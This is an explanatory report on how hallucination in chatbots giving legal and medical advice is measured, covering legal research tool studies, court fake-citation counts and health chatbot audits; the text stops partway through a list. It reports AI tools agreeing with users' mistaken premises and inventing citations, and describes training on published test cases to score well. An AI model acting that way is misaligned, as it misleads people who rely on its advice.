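# Hallucination in language models used for high-stakes advice: how it is measured, what causes it, and whether more test cases reduce it

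## What counts as a hallucination and how a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people now ask them about drug doses, court deadlines, taxes and benefit claims. Many of the answers are right, but some are fluent and false, and a reader cannot tell the two apart by tone. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it cites. Hallucinations are hard to count, partly because researchers do not all count the same thing.

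In an invented example, a tenant loses in small-claims court and asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. The chatbot replies that she has 60 days from the date of judgment, cites "Rule 14(b)" of the small-claims rules, and links to the court's website. The real limit in her state is 30 days. The reply contains several claims, meaning statements that someone could check one at a time: the length of the period, the day it starts, and the rule behind it. If the chatbot had said it did not know, or had declined to answer, researchers would record an abstention. If someone recorded her question with "30 days" as the reference answer, the pair would be a test case, which is a question with a known answer or a grading rule that people use to check a system.

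### How the reply comes about

The model writes its answer one token at a time, without looking the deadline up. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then uses these to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose that after "You have" the probabilities are 45% for "30", 35% for "60" and 20% for everything else. The software chooses one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the reply ends.

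If the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about one tenant in three reads "60", and a tenant who asks twice may get two different deadlines. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references in neurocritical care, lists among its limitations that the same prompt may not produce the same references again. Once "60" is in the text, the rest of the reply builds on it, so the rule number and the link are plausible continuations of a sentence that is already wrong.

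No step in the loop checks for truth. The probabilities first come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no true-or-false labels. Spelling mistakes fade as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but one court's appeal period is close to an arbitrary fact and may appear in the training text only a handful of times. Later stages of training can shift the probabilities towards right answers or abstention, though not completely. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) traces hallucinations to the data, the training and the generation of text, and notes that these causes can compound. In the tenant's case, sparse training data may have made a wrong answer more likely, and random sampling may then have selected it.

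Her question was also closed-book, meaning the model had to answer it without search or documents. Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model to answer from. In the most common set-up, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* outlines, software divides the source texts into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It then finds the chunks nearest to the question and adds them to the model's input. With the court's actual rules in the input, "30" becomes a much more likely next token. Retrieval makes answers better on average, but some remain false because the model still writes one token at a time and can misread the passage, blend it with something from training, or receive the rules of the wrong state.

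### Four ways for advice to fail

The reply could give the tenant a false deadline. It could give the right deadline but link to a page about court fees, which does not support the claim. It could cite a Rule 14(b) that does not exist. It could also make a harmful omission, where every statement is correct but the reply leaves out that she must post a bond with the appeal, and the clerk rejects her papers.

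Almost every study of hallucination counts false statements, but definitions differ in borderline cases. OpenAI describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which are false claims whatever the context, from faithfulness hallucinations, which are inconsistent with a given source even if they happen to be true. *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the text the user supplied (intrinsic). By this definition, an answer that has become wrong because the world has changed since training is not a hallucination.

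That exclusion makes more sense for someone studying models than for someone taking advice. If the legislature cut the appeal period from 60 days to 30 after the model's training ended, *HalluLens* would not count the chatbot's answer to the tenant as a hallucination, but she would still miss her deadline. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues more generally that the definition of hallucination affects what a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) measures.

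Invented links and unsupported claims need separate counts because their remedies differ. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems on 1,200 medical questions at the start of 2024. The four without web access produced working links only 40% to 70% of the time. For each model, the Internet Archive had a former page for at most 6.5% of the dead links, which suggests that the models had made most of them up. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one statement that none of its sources supported. The later journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports much the same for GPT-4o with search. These models are old now, so their percentages should not stand in for current ones, but it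 is still useful to know that search removed the invented links and left many claims unsupported.

Other studies of citations use finer categories or narrower definitions. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers sorted every citation by whether the source was real and whether it contained the information. One category was for links that led to the wrong source when that source still contained the right information. The neurocritical care study counts only invented references in its "hallucination rate", so a chatbot that got every dose wrong could still have a rate of zero.

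Omissions are usually not counted as hallucinations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which covers summaries of hospital stays, treats hallucinations as wrong things the text includes (errors of commission) and counts omissions separately. This leaves out many of the errors in medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on consultations that generalist doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions, and leaving an action they judged appropriate out of a plan was scored as a harm of omission. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, but the true share may be lower because the automated grader often scored an action as missing when the plan implied it without spelling it out. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models also had higher average scores for omission harm (0.79 to 2.28) than for commission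 harm (0.61 at most), although the scores came from Opus, which was also one of the models tested.

A lawyer reading the answer might spot a wrong deadline, but is less likely to notice that the answer fails to mention a bond, because an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with 10 claims in each. Of the 1,000 claims, 20 are wrong, and they appear in 12 of the answers. The claim-level rate, the share of individual claims that are wrong, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The response-level rate, the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, is 12 out of 100, or 12%. A company could truthfully advertise either figure.

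The gap depends on how the errors cluster and on how long the answers are. The same 20 errors could crowd into 2 answers or spread over 20. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the share of 10-claim answers with an error would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%,

so 12% means that the errors bunch together somewhat. Let the chatbot grow wordier, with 30 claims per answer and the same 2% chance, and the share rises to about 45%. Each sentence is as reliable as before, but the user now meets an error in almost every second answer.

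OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its responses contained more claims, and they had an error only 3% less often. *HalluScore* (2026) found a similar tendency on a question-answering test. Some models that wrote longer answers gave few outright false ones, but they gave more partly wrong answers than models that replied in a few words.

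Even two rates from a single test may not count the same errors. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers GPT-5 and older models, 12.7% of claims by the older model o3 are wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contain errors. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures are 4.5% and 4.8%, which are surprisingly close given that each answer contains about seven claims. Part of the reason is probably that the response-level figure counts only "major" incorrect claims. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the share of all claims that contain a factual error and the share of responses that contain at least one, without limiting either count to major errors. A model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers, finds the errors using web access.

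Abstentions complicate the sum further. OpenAI published results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of questions with single right answers. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. One can divide the wrong answers by all the questions. One can also leave out the abstentions, as *KGHaluBench* (2026) does for one of its rates. Or one can divide by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which is how *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines its hallucination rate:

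wrong ÷ (partly right + wrong + abstained)

Worked out for the two models, the three divisions give:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The last row measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, and o4-mini almost always did. The share of all questions answered wrongly can be much lower. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right, gets 4 wrong and abstains on 1 has a rate of 80% by this formula, although only 4% of its responses are wrong. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator.

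### When the stakes are high

Advice is high-stakes when the user acts on it, cannot easily check it, and may be unable to undo the harm. The tenant who believes she has 60 days files on day 45, after the real deadline, and cannot reopen her case. Companies testing their models tend to define high stakes by field instead. OpenAI, for example, builds its high-stakes set from difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Sorting by field is workable but rough, because it would include a harmless question about the history of contract law and leave out one about mixing two cleaning products, where a wrong answer could put someone in hospital.

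Checking is the condition that people underestimate, since a reply may come with a link, as the tenant's did. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, on health misinformation, divides checking into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user means to do. Citations often settle only the first question, and sometimes not even that. To go further, the tenant would have to find and read the rules herself, which is the work she wanted the chatbot to spare her. Patients may also lack the time, database access or background to check. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds that invented references can mislead patients who try to verify what they read. According to earlier research that *Verified Misguidance* (2026) summarises, people find an answer more credible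 when it has more citations, whether or not the sources support it.

### Two uses for a test case

The makers of the tenant's chatbot might add test cases to measure its rate of bad answers more precisely. Twelve bad answers in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 20%, while 1,200 in 10,000 would narrow that range to between 11% and 13%. The extra tests alone don't change the chatbot, so the next tenant may still read "60 days".

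Developers may also use failed test questions to change the system. If a chatbot gets a question about a court's rules wrong, they might add the current rules to the documents it retrieves from, rewrite its standing instructions, or train the model on the corrected answer. They can then add the question to a regression set, a collection of past failures that they rerun on every new version.

Passing old test questions is weak evidence that a model will pass new ones, as the NOHARM team showed. Wu and colleagues had published some of their medical cases and kept others private as a held-out test set, which nobody uses to change the system being measured. They then gave two models the published cases, placing them directly in the input of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and training MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not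 on the private ones.

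## Legal research tools tested by Stanford researchers

Lawyers must cite an authority for almost every point of law they put to a court, so an opponent or judge who looks up an invented case will not find it. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited fictional cases from ChatGPT. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, soon released AI tools that retrieve material from the companies' own legal databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

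Neither company published evidence for this. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of the tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study first released as a preprint in 2024. They found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

### The questions and the grading

The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the test began, so that they could not later select only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including bar exam problems without the multiple-choice options. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. In 22, the user had a false belief about the law. One of these asked for a case in which a pedestrian had stolen sunlight from someone's solar panels. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

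The team pasted each question into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, which had no access to search or documents.

Graders judged whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether the sources it cited supported it (whether it was "grounded"). A hallucination was an answer that was incorrect or that cited a source for something the source does not support. The study illustrates the labels with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

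| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | incomplete |
| No | hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | incomplete |

Graders marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, even an irrelevant one. They did not penalize omissions, so an accurate but incomplete answer still counted as correct. For the ten questions that asked for a formal case citation, they also marked formatting mistakes as errors, which is a very broad use of the word "hallucination". Leaving those ten questions out changes none of the four rates by more than about a percentage point.

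To check the grading, a fourth person re-marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and chose the same label for 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved. The study reports a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 36.5% agreement:

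(0.854 − 0.365) ÷ (1 − 0.365) ≈ 0.77

That level of agreement is good for legal work, but seven disagreements in 48 matter when the measured hallucination rate is 17%. The researchers later rechecked every answer they had labelled a hallucination, and the results barely changed.

### The rates

These percentages follow from the study's counts:

| | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | GPT-4 |
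|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 20% | 42% | 49% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 17% | 33% | 43% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 46% | 44% | 47% |

Each figure could be off by several percentage points because the sample is small. Even so, the last row shows a difference between Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, which have the same overall hallucination rate. Ask Practical Law AI's rate is that low because it failed to give a complete answer to most of the questions. When it did give one, the answer was wrong or wrongly sourced nearly half the time, about as often as GPT-4's.

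Westlaw's high rate partly reflects its long answers. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If each word carried the same risk as in Lexis+ AI's answers, then answers 1.6 times as long would contain a hallucination about

1 − 0.83¹·⁶ ≈ 26%

of the time. On this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between 17% and 33%. A lawyer still has to check the whole answer, so the extra errors are real for the person reading it.

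The comparison with GPT-4 probably makes the legal tools look a little better than it should. To make GPT-4's answers comparable, the researchers told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, but those instructions make a model more likely to guess. When asked who wrote ten obscure opinions, GPT-4 got nine wrong. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw got none wrong, but Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to seven and Westlaw to nine.

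Retrieval did not help with every type of question. On 20 questions about well-known rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Westlaw nine times. The question groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern makes sense. A famous rule appears so often in training text that a model can state it without searching, and a search may bring in side issues that the model gets wrong.

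These rates do not measure how often a tool fails in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and they write that they did not set out to estimate the rate across all the questions lawyers ask. They wanted to test the companies' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and hard questions are fair for that purpose. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says, in the present tense, that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate at a rate of 17% to 33%, although the products tested date from spring 2024 and LexisNexis brought out a second generation soon after the test.

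### How an error survives retrieval

In one of the study's examples, someone asked Lexis+ AI to name notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia, with a real citation.

The tool's first mistake was to accept that such a judge existed. Since no opinion of his exists, the search returned a document that merely resembled the question. Magesh and colleagues think it retrieved this short court order because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the word "judge" appears in it nine times. The model also misread the order. Its summary suggests that a Judge Ellis wrote the opinion, but Judge Brinkema wrote it, and Ellis had made an earlier ruling in the case. The decision was not notable either, since only one later case outside the same dispute had cited it.

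Other answers relied on law that no longer applied. Lexis+ AI told a user that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard. That standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* rather than *Casey* itself. *Reynolds* is a real decision that had not been overturned, and it describes the *Casey* standard.

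A lawyer in a hurry could check that answer and still believe it, because the link opens, the case is real, and the passage about undue burden is there. LexisNexis's own marker for whether a case is still good law was also positive for *Reynolds*. The statement is false because of a later decision that appears nowhere on the page.

Filtering out citations to overruled cases does not necessarily keep overruled law out of an answer. Westlaw flags such cases in red, and its AI tool never cited a flagged case in the answers that the researchers examined, but it sometimes repeated statements from those cases without citing them. The researchers suspect that the software writes the sentence first, then adds citations and leaves out any with a red flag. If so, readers would see the error without the red flag that could have warned them.

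A tool can also find the right document and misreport its contents. According to one Westlaw answer, a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker. Several other Westlaw answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided.

By comparing each wrong answer with the documents the tool had listed, the researchers worked out likely causes. An answer could have more than one, so the columns do not add up to 100%:

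| Share of hallucinated answers involving | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| a source that does not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| faulty reasoning or misreading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are inferences, because the tools list the documents they retrieve but not the passages the model receives. They suggest that the products need different repairs. Better search would address the most common cause of errors in Lexis+ AI but leave most of Westlaw's errors in place, because Westlaw's model often had suitable sources and misread them. Search can also require legal judgement. A bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash was really about negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved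 material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

### The dispute with the vendors

The researchers' first released results included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Critics said they should have tested AI-Assisted Research, which searches court decisions and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI answers only from articles about legal practice written by the company's in-house lawyers, which explains why it so often gave no complete answer. The criticism was fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. The company granted access after the results came out, and the researchers ran the same questions on it in the last week of May 2024. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

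LexisNexis responded that its own data showed a lower rate, which could well be true. Its customers may ask easier questions than the researchers did, and the company may also have counted hallucinations differently, because its claims concerned linked citations. It later said that it promised "not perfection", only linked citations free of hallucinations. The Wilgarten answer meets that standard because its link leads to a real case. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet it too. Thomson Reuters also used the term inconsistently. One of its executives seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, and another used it for any plausible answer that was completely false.

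The researchers published their full grading rules and released questions, answers and grades, so a critic can pick an answer and argue that they marked it wrongly. They held back a random half of the data for future tests. According to the 2025 article, the legal AI companies had reported no benchmark results. A company may honestly report a lower rate from private data, but nobody outside it can tell which questions it used or what it counted as an error. All the evidence on whether retrieval had eliminated false statements supports the researchers, but neither side has published a good estimate of how often these tools mislead lawyers in daily work.

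The researchers kept half of their questions private. LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters could use the published half to correct every answer to those questions without making its tools any better at new ones, which is the weakness the NOHARM experiment exposed in medical models. Testing the tools on the private questions would normally reveal this. But those questions are not entirely private, because the researchers could test the commercial tools only by typing every question into the companies' own websites.

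### Later tests of legal tools

In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI tested a newer group of products, consisting of three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search (*VLAIR*, 2025). Law firms supplied 200 US research questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their citations.

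Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer that reached the right conclusion could lose one point for a minor factual error or an omission. An accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't imply a hallucination rate of 20%. For example, if four answers out of ten earn three points and six earn two, the accuracy score is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The Stanford graders would have found no incorrect answers if all six lost their point through omissions, but would have recorded a hallucination rate of 60% if all six contained a small factual error.

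Vals AI also gave the questions to practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. On the overall score, which combines accuracy, citations and presentation, the lawyers averaged 69% and the AI products 74% to 78%. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and often lost points for missing elements, but they received fewer zeros. Incomplete and plainly wrong answers both lower the average, but a wrong answer is more dangerous to a client who acts on it.

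Some of the mistakes resemble those from 2024. One question asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that this meant selling securities and got full marks. AI products treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions. The test probably understates such failures, because the questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search.

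The main gap in the Vals AI report is its limited participation. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took the test and then did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. The published scores therefore cover only companies willing to release them, and cannot be used to judge whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved.

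Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has a different kind of test, in which a model must produce a piece of legal work from a folder of documents. In one example, the model must review the contracts of a company being sold for $458 million, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* runs 120 private tasks of this sort, with three language models as graders. A model gets credit for a task only if its work meets every requirement on a checklist. Since version 1.1 the graders also compare the work with the source documents, and a single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for that task to zero. The leaderboard includes models released as late as November 2026. Three of its entries, two from OpenAI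 and one from Meta, show how the parts of the score can diverge:

| Model | Full credit | Checklist items met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |

Astra for Law has the highest score of any model, but it still fails about four tasks in five. Nearly all of its failures are missed requirements rather than hallucinations, which average 0.03 per task, or three or four across the 120 tasks. Muse Spark meets more of the checklist than either OpenAI model, but its work contains about 200 material hallucinations. Its score is almost the same as that of GPT-6 Astra, which has three or four. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how often a model makes false statements, which the last column shows.

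The low figures in that column are encouraging, but legal research tools may still hallucinate. The task includes the documents, so the model does not have to search millions of court decisions for the right authority, which is where Lexis+ AI most often went wrong. The check also tests for conflicts with those documents, so it might miss a false statement about law they do not cover.

Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that comparing answers with an answer key can test a single skill but not legal work as a whole, because a response can name the right doctrine and apply it badly. This criticism is fair for simple answer keys but applies less well to the Stanford study, whose graders read each answer in full and would have marked a misapplied doctrine as an error.

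### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 cases at the end of December 2025. A copy of the database from May 2026 lists 1,398. By 12 October 2026, the database's page showed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor that consulted it that day.

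In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The same month, the Supreme Court of Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 in costs for a filing that contained five fabricated cases. Many of the other entries concern people representing themselves. They often received only a warning, but they had still argued their cases before a judge using nonexistent law generated by software.

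The count is not a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 0.2% of a million such filings, or about 11% of 20,000. The number of cases is also uncertain, because a fake citation enters the database only if someone notices it, the court deals with it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. He says he does not track all fake citations.

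For the same reason, the tripling since December does not show that the tools are getting worse. If three times as many people used AI for their filings and the error rate halved, the number of cases would still rise by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more suspicious, so they may be catching fakes they would have missed in 2024.

Most entries do not identify the software. Three from the last days of April 2026 name professional products, one listing Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and two listing LexisNexis tools. All three involve fabricated cases. Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, had advertised that the product "does not make up facts". Three entries cannot show how often these products fail, and an entry does not establish which program produced a given citation, particularly if the lawyer used several.

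The database is also likely to miss citations to real cases that do not support the argument, the kind of error that the Stanford researchers found most worrying. These are harder for an opponent to catch than invented cases, which a minute's search can expose, because the opponent has to read the decision and know how later courts have treated it.

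## Health answers judged by clinicians and by benchmarks

Judging a health answer usually takes an expert, whereas anyone can look up a court case. The expert has to decide how wrong or incomplete an answer must be before it counts as bad. Published rates of bad answers from chatbots range from about 5% to above 95%, and much of that spread comes from the questions the researchers chose and the faults they counted.

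### An audit designed to provoke errors

In April 2026, the medical journal BMJ Open published an audit of five publicly available chatbots by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues. In February 2025, the researchers had asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). They rated 75 answers (30%) "somewhat" problematic and 49 (19.6%) "highly" problematic.

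Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) describes prompts that resembled ordinary health searches, online misinformation or academic discussion, and that were designed to "strain" the chatbots towards false or harmful advice. One of them, which appears in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, asks how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The question assumes the benefits exist, so a chatbot that simply names an amount gives a bad answer. A good answer would explain that raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria. Another question, whether 5G causes cancer, is easier to answer correctly because a plain "no" is enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the chatbots did better on closed questions than on open ones.

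Testing leading questions is reasonable because people who have read misinformation do ask them. But the rate applies only to questions of this kind, and headlines such as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* omit that limit.

"Problematic" is also broader than "false". The experts scored answers for accuracy and completeness, so an answer with no false statements could still lose marks for what it left out. The 49.6% therefore combines false answers with incomplete ones, and the share containing a hallucination could be a good deal lower. CIDRAP overstates the ratings when it describes half of the answers as "inaccurate and incomplete".

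The audit also tested old chatbots. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, the last in a version available since November 2022. That version was more than two years old when the researchers tested it and more than three when the results came out. The audit is good evidence that early chatbots handled leading health questions badly, but not evidence of how current ones handle them.

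### How questions and definitions change the rate

Suppose a chatbot gives a problematic answer to 5% of ordinary health questions and to 60% of questions with a false premise. (Both figures are invented.) If a share *s* of the questions in a test has a false premise, the measured rate will be

0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.60 × *s*.

The same chatbot has a rate of 49% on a test with 80% false-premise questions and about 8% on a test with 5%. Adding another thousand questions in the first mixture would make the 49% more precise but no closer to 8%.

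Studies with gentler questions tend to report lower rates. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* tested five chatbots on 30 consumer-style questions about recurrent mouth ulcers. Reviewers coded 16 of the 150 answers, or about 11%, as potentially unsafe. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, 5.4% of chatbot answers about weight-loss surgery were rated incorrect, even though that label included answers missing key information. ChatGPT-3.5, which was also in the BMJ Open audit, had no incorrect answers in that study of weight-loss surgery.

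The researchers in the bariatric study also scored answers from human experts on the same scale, and 17.3% of those were incorrect. Few studies include such a baseline, and without one a reader may assume that doctors' answers are always correct.

Models can still give many problematic answers to ordinary questions. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues of answers to patients' requests for medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers was between 5% and 13%. Lay people's questions may also be harder for models, which were more likely to make errors on them in older tests described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*.

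The definition of hallucination can affect the measured rate even more than the choice of questions. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* covers 90 answers about sedation for medical procedures. The researchers found what they called confabulation in 86 of them, or 95.6%. In 84 of those, the faults were only minor, such as an overgeneralised or incomplete statement. The other two contained a moderate unsupported claim, and none was seriously misleading. Counting only moderate or major faults would give a rate of 2.2%.

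A rheumatology study allows a similar calculation. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a model graded 6,291 answers from chatbots that worked from treatment guidelines. It marked 6.0% of the answers as incorrect and 14.9% as partially correct, and 36.3% scored below the top mark for completeness. If every inaccurate or incomplete answer counted as problematic, the rate would be between 36% and 57%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The BMJ Open figure falls within that range, although the rheumatology questions were not designed to mislead chatbots.

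These grades are uncertain because the model grader agreed only weakly with physicians (0.38 after correction for chance). Some of the errors came from the guidelines. One answer stated that no drug of a certain class was approved for a form of spinal arthritis. The chatbot had repeated its guideline correctly, but regulators had since approved such drugs. A grader that compared the answer only with the guideline would have marked it correct.

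### General models and medical models

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that general models hallucinated less than models trained on medical texts. They tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information. They counted an output as a hallucination if it was factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence "in ways that could alter ...". That condition excludes many of the small faults that produced the 95.6% in the sedation study.

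The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Eleven models is a small sample, but the two groups hardly overlapped. Seven general and four medical models make 28 possible pairs, and the paper's test statistic (a Mann-Whitney U of 27) implies that the general model did better in 27 of them. Only four of the 330 ways to distribute four medical models among 11 ranks would separate the groups at least this sharply in either direction, so the probability of such a result by chance is 1.2%.

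Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge rather than narrow training. Their results fit that explanation, but the medical and general-purpose models also differ in other ways. MedGemma, a medical model that scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, is small enough for people to run on their own hardware. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, was Google's flagship. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after medical training to isolate the effect of that training. The result is still useful to a hospital choosing between products, because it shows that a medical model does not necessarily hallucinate less than a general-purpose one.

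Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to more than 97%, eliminating about three quarters of its failures. Across the models, it significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests. The gain is probably smaller for newer models, many of which already reason at length before they reply.

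Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge. *Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* describes an error of this type. ACE inhibitors, which are common blood pressure drugs, can cause a dry cough. Several models attributed a patient's cough to the drug even though the cough had begun before the treatment. Some repeated the mistake after the testers told them to construct a timeline.

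This affects what developers can do with a failed test case. An extra document can fill a gap in knowledge, but none about ACE inhibitors would have corrected the answer about the cough, because the model hadn't compared two dates in the question. Developers would also need test cases with other drugs and symptoms to learn whether a later version checked dates in general.

### Scoring the danger instead of counting errors

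A single rate treats all errors alike. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a score for language that could cause harm if a patient acted on it. The score looks for six kinds of language:

- instructions to start, stop or change a treatment
- statements that the patient should not do or take something
- specific doses
- advice to seek urgent care or to avoid care
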